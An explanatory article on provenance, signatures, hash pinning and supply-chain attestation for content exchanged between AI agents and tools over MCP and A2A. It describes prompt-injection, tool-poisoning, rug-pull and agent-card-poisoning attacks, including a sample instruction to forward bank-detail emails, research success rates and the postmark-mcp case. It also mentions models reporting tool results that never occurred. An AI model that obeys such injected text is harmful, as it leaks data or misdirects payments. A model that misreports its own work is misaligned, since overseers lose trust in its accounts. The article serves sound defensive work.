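# Provenance and Chain of Custody for Content Passing Between AI Agents and Tools

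## What counts as provenance when agents and tools exchange content?

Provenance is a record of where content came from, what it derives from and who handled it. The chain of custody is the part of that record that lists every holder in order and what each one did to the content. Auction houses keep provenance records for paintings, police forces keep them for evidence, and software companies have begun to keep them for the programs they ship. AI agents need similar records because they act on text from other companies' systems, often after several programs have shortened or rewritten it.

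An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets the model take actions. Its tools are the outside programs it calls, such as a mail search, a database query or a payment form. Agents usually reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. A tool server first sends the agent its tool definitions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the agent's software sends the call, and the server returns a tool result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result may hold text, images, audio, links, embedded files or structured data. Errors in running a tool also come back as results, and the agent's software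 should show them to the model so it can correct itself.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent hands work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the freeze of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. An agent publishes an agent card, a document with its name, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent usually opens a task, a numbered unit of work, and delivers its output as artifacts. Messages and artifacts consist of parts, which hold text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data.

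A hop is one transfer of content from one program to another. It can carry tool definitions, agent cards, calls, results, error messages, requests and whole files. Much of this ends up as text in a model's input.

### The supplier payment

Suppose an employee tells her AI assistant, from vendor A, to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant has no bank details for the supplier, so it asks a research agent from vendor B. The research agent searches the company's mailbox through a mail tool that vendor C runs, finds an email with an account number, and returns a two-sentence summary. The assistant then pays the invoice.

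| Hop | What crosses | What the receiver knows about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | "Pay the supplier's invoice" | The employee logged in and typed it |
| Assistant to research agent (A2A) | A request for the bank details | Vendor A's credentials, but not whether a person asked |
| Research agent to mail tool (MCP) | A search call | The caller's credentials, and an application name that the caller wrote itself |
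| Mail tool to research agent (MCP) | The text of an email | Which server answered; the email's author only as the email states it |
| Research agent to assistant (A2A) | A summary with an account number | Vendor B's agent sent it |
| Assistant to bank | A payment order | The assistant holds the employee's permission to pay |

Every A2A message has a role field, but the value "user" is misleading because A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines it as a message from client to server. The assistant is the client, so its request carries the user role whether the employee typed the words, the model composed them or they came from text planted in a web page. The other fields identify the message, the conversation and the task, and none records where the content came from. A vendor could write the origin into the free-form metadata field, but another vendor's agent would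 have no agreed way to read it.

MCP results carry hardly any more information about provenance. Their standard annotations cover the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change. An embedded file also has an address, which is the closest thing to a stated source. In the example, the mail tool returns plain text, and the only hint of an author is the "From" line inside it. The server's name does not reliably identify the source either. Model Context Protocol warns clients that two servers may use the same name. If the tool declared an output schema, the research agent's software can check the result against it. This checks only the format of the data, so it cannot distinguish a fraudster's account number from the supplier's when both have the same format.

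The assistant, at the end of the chain, has the least information about where the account number came from, because A2A assumes opaque agents, which cooperate without access to each other's memory, tools or internal state. This lets vendor B keep the workings of its product private, but it also means the assistant can't learn from the protocol that an email was involved. The research agent's summary could be identical whether it found the account number in a signed contract or in a message that arrived ten minutes ago, even though the source matters greatly when making a payment.

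Tracing fills a little of the gap. Model Context Protocol describes how the July 2026 version of MCP fixed the names of certain trace fields, so that one trace can follow a call from the application through the tool server to whatever the server calls next. An engineer can then see that the mail search and the summary belonged to one run. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, still faults MCP for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism of tracing seems harsh given those fields, but the criticism of logging seems fair, since the same version deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favour of outside tools. For provenance, the weakness of tracing is that a trace identifier is an unsigned string that each program copies forward, so it links events without proving who produced the content.

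### Five properties

People call content "trusted" or "verified" when they mean at least five different things, and the payment can fail on each of them separately.

Integrity means that the bytes have not changed since some earlier moment. A faulty program that drops a digit from the account number violates integrity. Authenticity means that the party named as the source produced the content. If a fraudster writes to the company in the supplier's name, his email has integrity, because it arrives exactly as he wrote it, but it is not authentic.

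Provenance is wider than both. The assistant would have provenance for the account number if it came with a record showing, say, that the supplier's mail server sent the email on 3 March, that vendor C's tool returned it unaltered, and that vendor B's model wrote the summary from it and two other emails. An accurate record can still be alarming, for example if one of the other emails came from a free webmail address registered the day before. Within provenance, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between what influenced an output and what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause a payment without providing any valid support for it.

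Authority to instruct is the right to have the agent do something. The employee has this authority for this invoice. The supplier does not, even when its email is authentic. The email can be a good source for which account the supplier uses, but it does not give the supplier the right to tell the company's assistant to skip the second approval.

In the payment example, truth means that the account belongs to the supplier. The other four properties don't guarantee this, because a clerk at the supplier can mistype a digit, and a thief with the clerk's password can write from the right mailbox. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a preprint from the company Cygnux Labs, describes a similar case. One agent asks another to refund $120 and claims that a named person approved refunds up to $200 for the order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a certain address. The receiver can be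 certain which agent sent the message and still have only that agent's word for all three claims. As Ghosh writes, "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". A statement can also be true without having any provenance, as when a model guesses the account number correctly.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A conventional payments program reads an account number into a field, and unless the program has a bug, nothing written in that field can make it send the money somewhere else. A language model has no such field and reads its whole context as one sequence. An individual's draft filed with the IETF (2025), an internet standards body, describes an agent's context as the information available to it when it responds, including the prompt, earlier messages and tools. Developers mark off segments of the context and train models to give some more weight than others, but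 the model has learned this separation, and it can fail.

Prompt injection exploits this. The term covers any text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction although no authorised party gave it. The email in the example might contain a line in white type on a white background, instructing AI systems to report the account number below it and leave out the older one. If vendor B's model follows this instruction, the summary still looks ordinary. The assistant receives only the summary, so it can't see the injected line, which stays in the mailbox.

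The text can arrive in an agent's card as well as in an email. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), an agent copied other agents' cards word for word into its planning prompt, and the model treated the contents of a poisoned card as part of the planning rather than as a description. This was a demonstration by one vendor, a maker of test equipment, but the route it used is ordinary, because a model can hardly choose among agents without reading their cards. The A2A Project accordingly tells developers in *a2a-samples* to treat cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses from outside agents as untrusted input.

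Ghosh gives two more reasons why agents are a harder case than ordinary services. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence even when nobody has attacked the agent. Also, once one agent accepts a false claim, every agent after it uses that claim as a premise.

Treating all outside content as untrusted is sensible, but an assistant that trusted none of it could not make the payment, because the account number has to come from outside. The assistant needs a reason to prefer one outside text to another. The obvious reason is where the text came from, if the assistant can check that. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-resistant records. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some.

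### Hashes, signatures and logs

The tools for making a record checkable are older than AI agents. A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short, fixed-length value, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Changing one digit of the account number changes the whole value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same value. A hash on its own helps only if the receiver got it by a route the attacker does not control, because otherwise the attacker can replace both the content and the hash.

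A digital signature ties the hash to a party. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and only the holder of the private key can feasibly make one. The signature alone doesn't show whose key it is, so a certificate authority can sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to a given name. The verifier accepts the authority's key without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. A2A 1.0 lets an agent's owner sign the agent's card. Ghumare cautions that the signature protects the card, but the client must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

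Signatures cover bytes, and the same data can have more than one set of bytes. Take these two records in JSON, the text format in which agents and tools mostly write their data:

`{"supplier":"S-118","account":"4471"}`

`{"account":"4471","supplier":"S-118"}`

Any program reads the same facts from both records, but their hashes differ, and a signature over the upper record fails on the lower one. This can happen without an attacker, because common JSON libraries in Rust and Python order fields differently, according to a comment in the code of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library for A2A. Canonicalization removes the problem by rewriting the data into one fixed form before it is hashed. The usual scheme for JSON, RFC 8785, sorts the fields, drops optional spaces, writes each number in its shortest form and escapes as few characters as it can. Trusted Shops' *test vectors* describe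 how to test an implementation by parsing the JSON, canonicalizing it, comparing first the bytes and then the hash with the expected values, and finally checking the signature.

RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision floating point, which cannot represent every whole number above 2<sup>53</sup>. If someone writes the payment account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as JSON numbers, an ordinary implementation turns both into the lower one, so a signature over one account is also valid for the other. Writing account numbers as JSON strings prevents this.

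A signer can also sign two conflicting statements and show each to a different party. Transparency logs are append-only records meant to expose this, and most are built as Merkle trees. Suppose vendor C logs eight tool results. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight values in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those together to get the root, which the operator signs. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The verifier combines them with the hash of the third entry and checks that the result equals the signed root.

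Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries has ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs 30 hashes.

A related proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. An operator could still keep different histories for different audiences, so some logs rely on outside witnesses, who countersign a root only if it is consistent with every root they saw before. The log doesn't verify the content of its entries, so it would preserve a forged email as securely as a real one.

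### What TLS covers

TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, would normally protect every network hop in the supplier payment. The two ends agree on secret keys, and the server shows a certificate (in mutual TLS, the client does too). After that, nobody in between can read the bytes or alter them unnoticed. This protection ends when the receiving program decrypts the bytes. The research agent receives the email over one TLS connection and sends its summary over another, so the account number in the summary could differ from the one in the email even if both connections work perfectly.

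Showing the assistant a recording of the earlier connection would not help, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same keys for the data and vendor B could have written the recording. A signature, however, travels with the content. If vendor C signed the email text and vendor B passed it on unchanged, the assistant could check the signature against vendor C's key without relying on vendor B.

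An apparent single hop may also be two or three, because companies put gateways in front of their tool servers. The July version of MCP places the method and tool name in HTTP headers so that gateways can route and authorise calls without opening the message body. To read those headers, a gateway has to end the TLS connection and open a new one, so it can also read and change the body. This makes the gateway a holder in the chain of custody, although the research agent may not know it exists.

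## How are tool definitions and agent cards signed?

A language model chooses among tools by reading their definitions, so a tool's publisher can put text in front of the model. The definition of vendor C's mail tool might describe mailbox search and then include an instruction that the agent must first forward any message containing bank details to an outside address. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The model reads all the definitions before it picks a tool, so the poisoned text can take effect even if the model never calls the poisoned tool.

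A definition can also start out harmless and change later. The user approves the mail tool in March, vendor C adds the forwarding instruction in May, and the agent's software loads the new text under the old approval. This is commonly called a rug pull. Several groups propose signatures for both problems. Signatures help, but much of the protection against rug pulls comes from the simpler step of comparing the new text with the text the user approved.

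### How often poisoned definitions work

The most recent measurements come from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). The researchers ran 45 attacks, 26 of them in tool descriptions, against 18 models in 12 agent frameworks between 22 and 24 July 2026. Each agent had a harmless task, five legitimate tools for files and web requests, and a connection to a malicious server that tried to make it send a planted secret to an address the researchers controlled. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The rate depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

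Success here usually means that the agent sent a call aimed at the attacker. The researchers' server received the secret in only 255 of 9,215 runs, or about 2.8%. That figure underestimates real harm, because in 1,067 other runs the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing onward. Wording also affected the success rate, and an instruction in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step worked 66% of the time.

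*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that an older benchmark, MCPTox, ran 1,348 malicious cases over 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. The July results don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, while two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%, but Mistral's largest model did worse than its smaller and older ones. All the attacks build on published techniques, so a low rate may partly mean that the model had seen similar text in training.

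Shaikh and Montaruli give no separate success rate for rug pulls, but once the changed text reaches the model, it is an ordinary poisoned definition. They also read the code of the twelve frameworks and found that none inspected tool descriptions or compared them with earlier versions. Apart from a few design features that happened to help, any resistance had to come from the model.

### Signing a definition, step by step

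Suppose vendor C wants to sign the definition of its mail tool.

1. Vendor C chooses which fields the signature will cover. They should include everything the model may read: the name, the description, the input and output schemas with any text inside them, and the annotations. Attacks through annotations worked in 24.3% of runs in the July tests, so a signature over the description alone would leave an attacker plenty of room. Vendor C also adds its own name and a version number.
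2. Its software canonicalizes these fields.
3. The software hashes the resulting bytes.
4. Vendor C signs the hash with its private key and attaches the signature and an identifier for the key.
5. It publishes the matching public key, for example at an address under its own domain.
6. When the agent's software (the client, from here on) loads the definition, it repeats the canonicalization and the hash and checks the signature. It has to do this before the model sees any of the text.
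7. The client then looks up the version that the user last approved. If the hashes match, it loads the tool. If they differ, it shows the user what changed and asks again.

Some content remains unsigned even when the signed fields are chosen carefully. For example, a tool definition gives the icon as a web address. The signature covers the address but not the image, which the address's owner can change after signing.

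Canonicalization also needs care. RFC 8785 keeps lists in their original order, but at least one of the designs below sorts them. Sorting is harmless in that design's own short documents but could be dangerous in a tool's schema, because the schema language has some lists whose order matters. A schema that expects an account number followed by an amount could then have the same hash as one that expects the amount first.

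### Hash pinning

A client can compare a tool definition with the approved version without a signature. It stores a hash of each definition when the user first approves it, recomputes the hash at every later load, and stops if the two differ. The publisher does not need a key or even knowledge of the check. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this check as part of a minimal defence, alongside a scan of the text for suspicious phrases.

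A hash can reveal that something changed but not what, so a useful client would also keep the approved text and show the difference. The client has to keep its pins between sessions, since all twelve frameworks request the tool list at most once per session. It should also pin each tool separately, because the list may depend on the caller's credentials under the July version of MCP, and a hash of the whole list could change only because the user gained a permission.

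A publisher's signature can fix two weaknesses of pinning. Pinning accepts whatever arrives first, and it cannot distinguish vendor C's routine update from an attacker's edit, so the user gets the same warning for both. People who see many such warnings tend to click through them. A signature at least lets the client verify that the new text came from the holder of vendor C's key.

| What happens | Does a hash pin catch it? | Does a publisher's signature catch it? |
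|---|---|---|
| The publisher hides instructions in the first version | No | No |
| Another server copies a known tool's name and description | No | Yes, if the client knows the real publisher's key |
| A gateway or cache alters the definition | Yes, after the first approval | Yes, from the first load |
| The publisher changes the definition after approval | Yes | No, because the new signature is valid too |
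| Someone serves an older signed version again | Yes | No, unless the client refuses lower version numbers |
| The publisher changes the tool's code and leaves the definition alone | No | No |

Researchers usually describe a rug pull as an attack in which the publisher itself turns malicious. The protection therefore comes from the pin, and the signature adds little. The signature helps when someone other than the publisher makes the change, such as an intruder who controls vendor C's server but not its signing key. This requires vendor C to keep the key somewhere other than that server.

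A malicious first version passes both checks because it is exactly what its publisher meant to distribute, so a person or program has to read the text to catch it. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately mentioned a neighbouring tool. It missed attacks in other languages, which were among the most successful. A cruder rule worked surprisingly well against copied tools. The Pydantic AI framework refuses to load two tools with the same name, and this alone blocked 14 of the 45 attacks.

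### ETDI

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in *ETDI* (2025), combines a publisher's signature with a rule about versions. Any change to a definition, including the permissions it requests, needs a new version number, a new signature and a new approval from the user. (The paper uses "tool poisoning" for a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one, which signatures are much better at stopping than hidden instructions.)

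The published pseudocode checks the signature first and then looks up the approved version. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, the client logs tampering and asks the user again. If the number is higher, it also asks the user again. If the number is lower, the code logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. Without such a policy, it stores the older version as approved, so an attacker could bring back a validly signed definition with a known flaw.

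Bhatt and colleagues also describe a variant built on OAuth, a common standard for issuing access tokens with limited permissions. An identity provider issues a token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, and a provider can revoke a token quickly if a publisher's credentials leak. A token that identifies the tool only by name and version number would stay valid if someone altered the description without changing the number, so the client still needs the hash.

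The ETDI paper's own example of a rug pull is harder for ETDI to handle than the paper suggests. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and weeks later its owner alters the code on the server so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The tool's definition may stay the same, in which case the signature and hash still match. The paper proposes including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of its interface, but the code can become harmful without changing the interface. Build attestations, which tie a program to its source code, address this problem more directly. The paper refers to demonstration code but reports no measurements.

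### Signed calls and signed servers

Two later designs use similar vocabulary but sign other things. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing each tool call. After the model chooses a tool, a layer between the model and the tool writes a manifest, *M* = (*M<sub>u</sub>*, *M<sub>m</sub>*, *τ*). *M<sub>u</sub>* holds what the user can see of the request, *M<sub>m</sub>* holds the tool, its permitted scope and other technical details, and *τ* is a timestamp. The layer checks the manifest against the operator's policy, canonicalizes and signs it, verifies the signature before the call runs, and adds the manifest to a transparency log.

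They tested this with batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic manifests and requests from three language models. Among the valid manifests they mixed expired, malformed, replayed and unauthorised ones, as well as some with bad signatures. In four simulated settings, such as healthcare and finance, the layer rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid manifests, and checking one took under 5 milliseconds on average. They then removed one component at a time:

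| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replays detected | Audit record complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No timestamp check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No transparency log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No canonicalization | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

The pattern is plausible, since each component mainly protects what it should, but the numbers should be read with caution. The settings table still has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of repetitions, so nobody could reproduce the results from it. About one in five verifications failed at every batch size, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute partly to slow distribution of revoked keys. Unless most of those failures were the deliberately invalid manifests, the failure rate would be too high for a payment system.

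The description of the log also has a problem. The log is supposed to be a Merkle tree, but one formula updates the root as *R<sub>t+1</sub>* = *H*(*R<sub>t</sub>* ∥ *H*(*M<sub>t+1</sub>*)), where *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two values end to end. This formula produces a simple chain. To prove that an early entry is in a chain, the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry, so the short proofs that the paper claims would not be available.

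The company running the agent signs the manifest, and does so after the model has read the tool descriptions. If a poisoned description leads the model to make a call that the policy allows, the layer will sign that call like any other. The signatures can later show which calls the system authorised, but not why the model made them.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes mcp-attested, a component that checks a signed statement about a tool server. It is part of an agent product from Metere's company, Enclawed. The server publishes the statement, called a clearance assertion, at a fixed address. The assertion gives the server's identity and the sensitivity level of the data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". Before the first call, the client checks that the signing key is on the client's own fixed list, that the key is authorized for the stated level,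 that the signature is valid, and that the level is high enough for the task. The assertion can also list the web hosts from which it is valid, which prevents a server on any other host from using a copy.

The client keeps a list of permitted tool names for each server it accepts, and it refuses calls to any other tool before anything reaches the network. For example, an agent using Google's Gmail server could search and draft messages but could not call a tool that deletes them, even if an attacker used prompt injection to make it try.

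Metere tested these checks by having a language model invent 27,025 different misleading tool names and 14,378 forged assertions. The client rejected them all, but this is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because the client accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. An earlier round of attacks was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how the software tied an assertion to its host, which Metere then fixed.

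The assertion does not cover tool descriptions or schemas. If vendor C kept the tool name `search` but rewrote its description, the server would still pass verification. Metere leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring software, which would use the verified server identity to keep a history of each tool's definition.

### Agent cards in A2A

A2A 1.0 makes signing an agent card optional but specifies how to do it. The signature uses JSON Web Signature (JWS), a common format for signing JSON data. The signer removes the card's `signatures` field, since a signature can't cover itself, canonicalizes the rest under RFC 8785, and signs the result together with a header.

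The header specifies the signature algorithm and a key identifier, `kid`. It may also include a web address, `jku`, where the client can download the public key, or the client can look up the identifier in its own store of trusted keys. A card may carry several signatures, so an owner can move to a new key without locking out clients that have only the old one.

The key's download address, `jku`, needs a separate check because the card's author chooses it. A fraudster could copy vendor B's card, put in his own service address, sign the card with his own key and set `jku` to a page he controls. A client that fetched the key from that page would find the signature valid. The client therefore has to confirm that the key belongs to vendor B, either by checking its key store or by requiring the `jku` address to be under vendor B's domain.

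Like a tool definition, a card can be correctly signed and still contain hidden instructions. Its author's signature would not have made the poisoned card in Keysight's demonstration any safer. The specification defines this signature only for cards. Messages, tasks and artifacts have no signature field of their own, so in the supplier payment the assistant could verify vendor B's card but would have no signature to check for the summary that contains the account number.

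### What MCP requires

MCP had nothing comparable in its July 2026 version. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool definition can include a title, icons, an output schema and annotations in addition to the basic fields, but it has no field for a signature, hash or version number. *Key Changes*, Model Context Protocol's list of differences from the previous version, has no entry on signing definitions either.

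Signatures are somewhat more useful now that servers must state how long a client may reuse a tool list and whether shared intermediaries may store it. A client could therefore receive vendor C's definitions from another company's cache, and only a signature from vendor C could show that the cache had not changed the text.

When a server's tools change, it should also notify any client that has asked for such notices. This helps with honest servers, but a malicious one can choose not to send the notice. The maintainers of the MCP software kit made much the same point when they rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about rug pulls, saying the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". But that review can miss a rug pull, because a user who sees a request to forward an email can't tell from the request that a changed tool description prompted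 it.

When the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, opened as a preview in September 2025, it required publishers to prove their right to the names they used. Publishing under a company's domain required proof of control of that domain, and publishing under a GitHub name required a login to the matching account. These checks make it harder to impersonate a known company in the catalogue, but they cannot detect changes to the tool definitions, which the client receives later from the running server.

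There is little evidence on how many publishers sign anything. Metere wrote in June 2026 that public MCP servers publish no attestation documents, and his own product has to use a locally signed substitute for Google's. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had no authentication. This is rough evidence about signing, but operators who don't require authentication seem unlikely to manage signing keys.

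### Core protocol or extension?

Metere argues that signing should be part of the MCP specification, even though his own mechanism works without changing it. A signed document is useful only to clients that know its format and the order of the checks. If every vendor invents its own format, a tool publisher has to produce several versions, and most will produce none. Only the owner of the specification can set one format for everyone, and the official SDKs could then turn the check on by default. He adds that an optional document places no burden on those who ignore it, and that the change will be harder to make once many more clients connect to servers without checking them.

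One argument for leaving signing out of MCP's core is that a common format doesn't settle the difficult questions, above all whose keys a client should trust. A hospital and a hobbyist will answer that differently. MCP's maintainers have also been moving features out of the core, and the July version added a field in which clients and servers can declare optional extensions. An extension could change quickly if its first design proved faulty. A registry could also be a good place for signatures because it already checks publishers' names, although it would do little for the private servers that companies run internally.

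A recent change to MCP gives each side some support. Metere offered his document at a fixed web address and, as a second option, inside MCP's opening handshake. Eight weeks later, the July version of MCP removed the handshake, which broke the second option but not the first. This shows that a design outside the core can survive a change to the core, but also that such a change can easily break someone else's security feature.

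The format seems to belong in the core as an optional field, as it does in A2A, with the choice of keys left to the organisations that run the agents. Hash pinning needs no agreement on format or keys, since any client can store a hash today, but nobody has accepted responsibility for doing it. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations about unchecked tool content, and all five were rejected. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass the information on unchanged, while Microsoft answered that its AutoGen documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

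## What can software supply-chain attestation prove about an agent?

A signed tool definition covers the text that the model reads, but not the program behind the tool. Companies have a similar problem with all the software they install, because the file they download may not match the source code, even when that code is public and well reviewed. Supply-chain attestation addresses this with signed statements about how the file was built. Three projects provide most of the standards and tools: in-toto defines the format of the statements, SLSA sets rules for what they contain and who writes them, and Sigstore provides the signatures.

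### in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) argues that securing each step of software production separately still lets attackers alter files between steps. In its design, the project's owner first signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the files that went in (the materials) and the files that came out (the products). The layout can require that the build step uses exactly the source file that the release step produced. If somebody swaps the file in between, the hashes differ and the user's software rejects the package.

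Torres-Arias and colleagues checked three in-toto deployments against 30 past attacks and concluded that in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. Cloud companies such as Datadog were already using it to protect more than 8,000 deployments. The in-toto project later defined a more general statement made up of a subject, which identifies an object by its hash, a predicate type, which gives the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim.

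SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, recommends these statements for recording builds. The current version, 1.2, has four build levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record shows how the producer built the package, but it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| L2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
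| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

From L2 upwards, the build service writes the record rather than the developer. At L3, a developer can run any commands during her build, but she can't make the service attest that the code came from a different repository. Version 1.2 also brought back a separate source track, which grades how well a project keeps its code history and enforces its rules for changing the code.

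With Sigstore, signers don't have to guard a long-lived key. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design document for an MCP security tool, describes the procedure. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub or Google account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The signer's software signs with the key and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log. The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks it, but the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. An automated build job can also log in, and its certificate identifies a repository and branch instead of a person.

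Anyone who takes over the account can create signatures in its owner's name. The log can't prevent this, but it makes the forged signatures public, so the owner can find them by watching the log.

### A mail server from a public repository

Suppose vendor C publishes the code of its mail server, and the company wants to install the server on its own machines. A hosted service builds the package from vendor C's repository and issues an L3 attestation:

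| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | The package's file name and SHA-256 hash |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Predicate | The build service, the type of build, the repository and version it started from, and the dependencies it recorded |
| Signer | The build service, using a key that vendor C's build steps cannot read |

Before installation, the company's software should make four checks.

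1. It hashes the downloaded package and compares the result with the subject.
2. It verifies the signature and looks up the build service in the company's own list of trusted services. The list sets a maximum level for each service, so one that claims L3 may count only as L2.
3. It checks that the predicate type is the expected one.
4. It compares the repository, build type and other parameters with expected values, and rejects any parameter it does not recognise.

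The fourth check needs information from outside the attestation, because the company has to know which repository is correct. It can accept the repository named in the first version and watch for later versions that name a different one, or it can rely on a list from the producer or the package registry.

If everything matches, the company knows that a service it trusts built the package from vendor C's public code. This partly solves the problem of the wallpaper tool in the ETDI paper, whose owner secretly added code to upload documents. If the owner added that code only to the package, the hash would no longer match the attestation. If he added it to the repository, every check would pass, but anyone could read the new code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) rightly warns against treating build attestations as proof that software is safe or that a person authorised its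 use. Build attestations also don't cover dependencies, so an L3 package can contain a library with no provenance.

These checks require a package to hash. In the supplier payment example, vendor C runs the mail tool on its own servers, so its customers never receive the program and can't hash it. Vendor C could therefore run a different program from the one it published. Only an attestation of the running code, for example from hardware, could rule this out.

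### Models, prompts and servers

SLSA can apply to any fixed piece of data, even if the build step leaves it unchanged. A system prompt or a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed) could therefore have provenance that ties it to a reviewed version in a repository.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry group behind SLSA, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing model weights. The tool hashes a model's files and signs a single list of the hashes. A company can then confirm that it has loaded the weights the publisher released. This is less useful than the equivalent for code, because a reviewer can read source code but can't look through billions of numbers for a hidden behaviour. The Sigstore project also has a tool for signing A2A agent cards with a login identity.

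*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a whole agent before the model runs. It compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. The monitor was tested in a simulation, and the measurements were unsigned because the same process made and checked them. A signature would matter if one vendor wanted to know which prompt another vendor's agent was using.

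For MCP servers, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signed record that combines a hash of the tool's definition, its version, a timestamp and a hash of its dependencies. The server signs this record itself, so a malicious server could list harmless dependencies and load others. SLSA avoids this problem by having the build service sign. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) adds that an ordinary list of software components is incomplete for an MCP server, because the server's descriptions and schemas also influence what the agent does.

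Supply-chain attestation for agents does not appear to be widely used. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) found that MCP registries served mainly as directories, and it called for registries that support verifiable servers. By February 2026, Assay had delivered signing with local keys, but signing through Sigstore was still pending.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service for sending email. In September 2025, a developer copied the code of its official MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the version that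 turned malicious. Postmark said it had no part in the package and had not published its server on npm.

Koi seems to have exaggerated the scale. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later, whereas Koi wrote that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Koi also guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were active, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were using it. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total.

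Pinning the tool definitions would probably not have helped, since Koi found that only the one line of code had changed. Whether attestation would have helped depends on what the user required and expected:

- If the developer uploaded the package from his own computer without provenance, a company that insisted on provenance would have refused every version. It would also have had to refuse any honest package without provenance.
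- The developer could have used a hosted build service. The provenance would then have named his own repository, and a user who had accepted that repository for the first version would have seen no change in the sixteenth.
- A user who expected Postmark's official repository would have rejected the package from the start, including the harmless versions. But there was no official npm package to compare it with, and SLSA does not yet cover attackers who trick users into choosing the wrong package.

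Attestation alone would therefore probably not have stopped the attack. Users needed a reliable link between Postmark's name and its repository, which a registry could supply by checking publishers' names. A user who had pinned the version to 1.0.15 would also have been safe, even without signatures.

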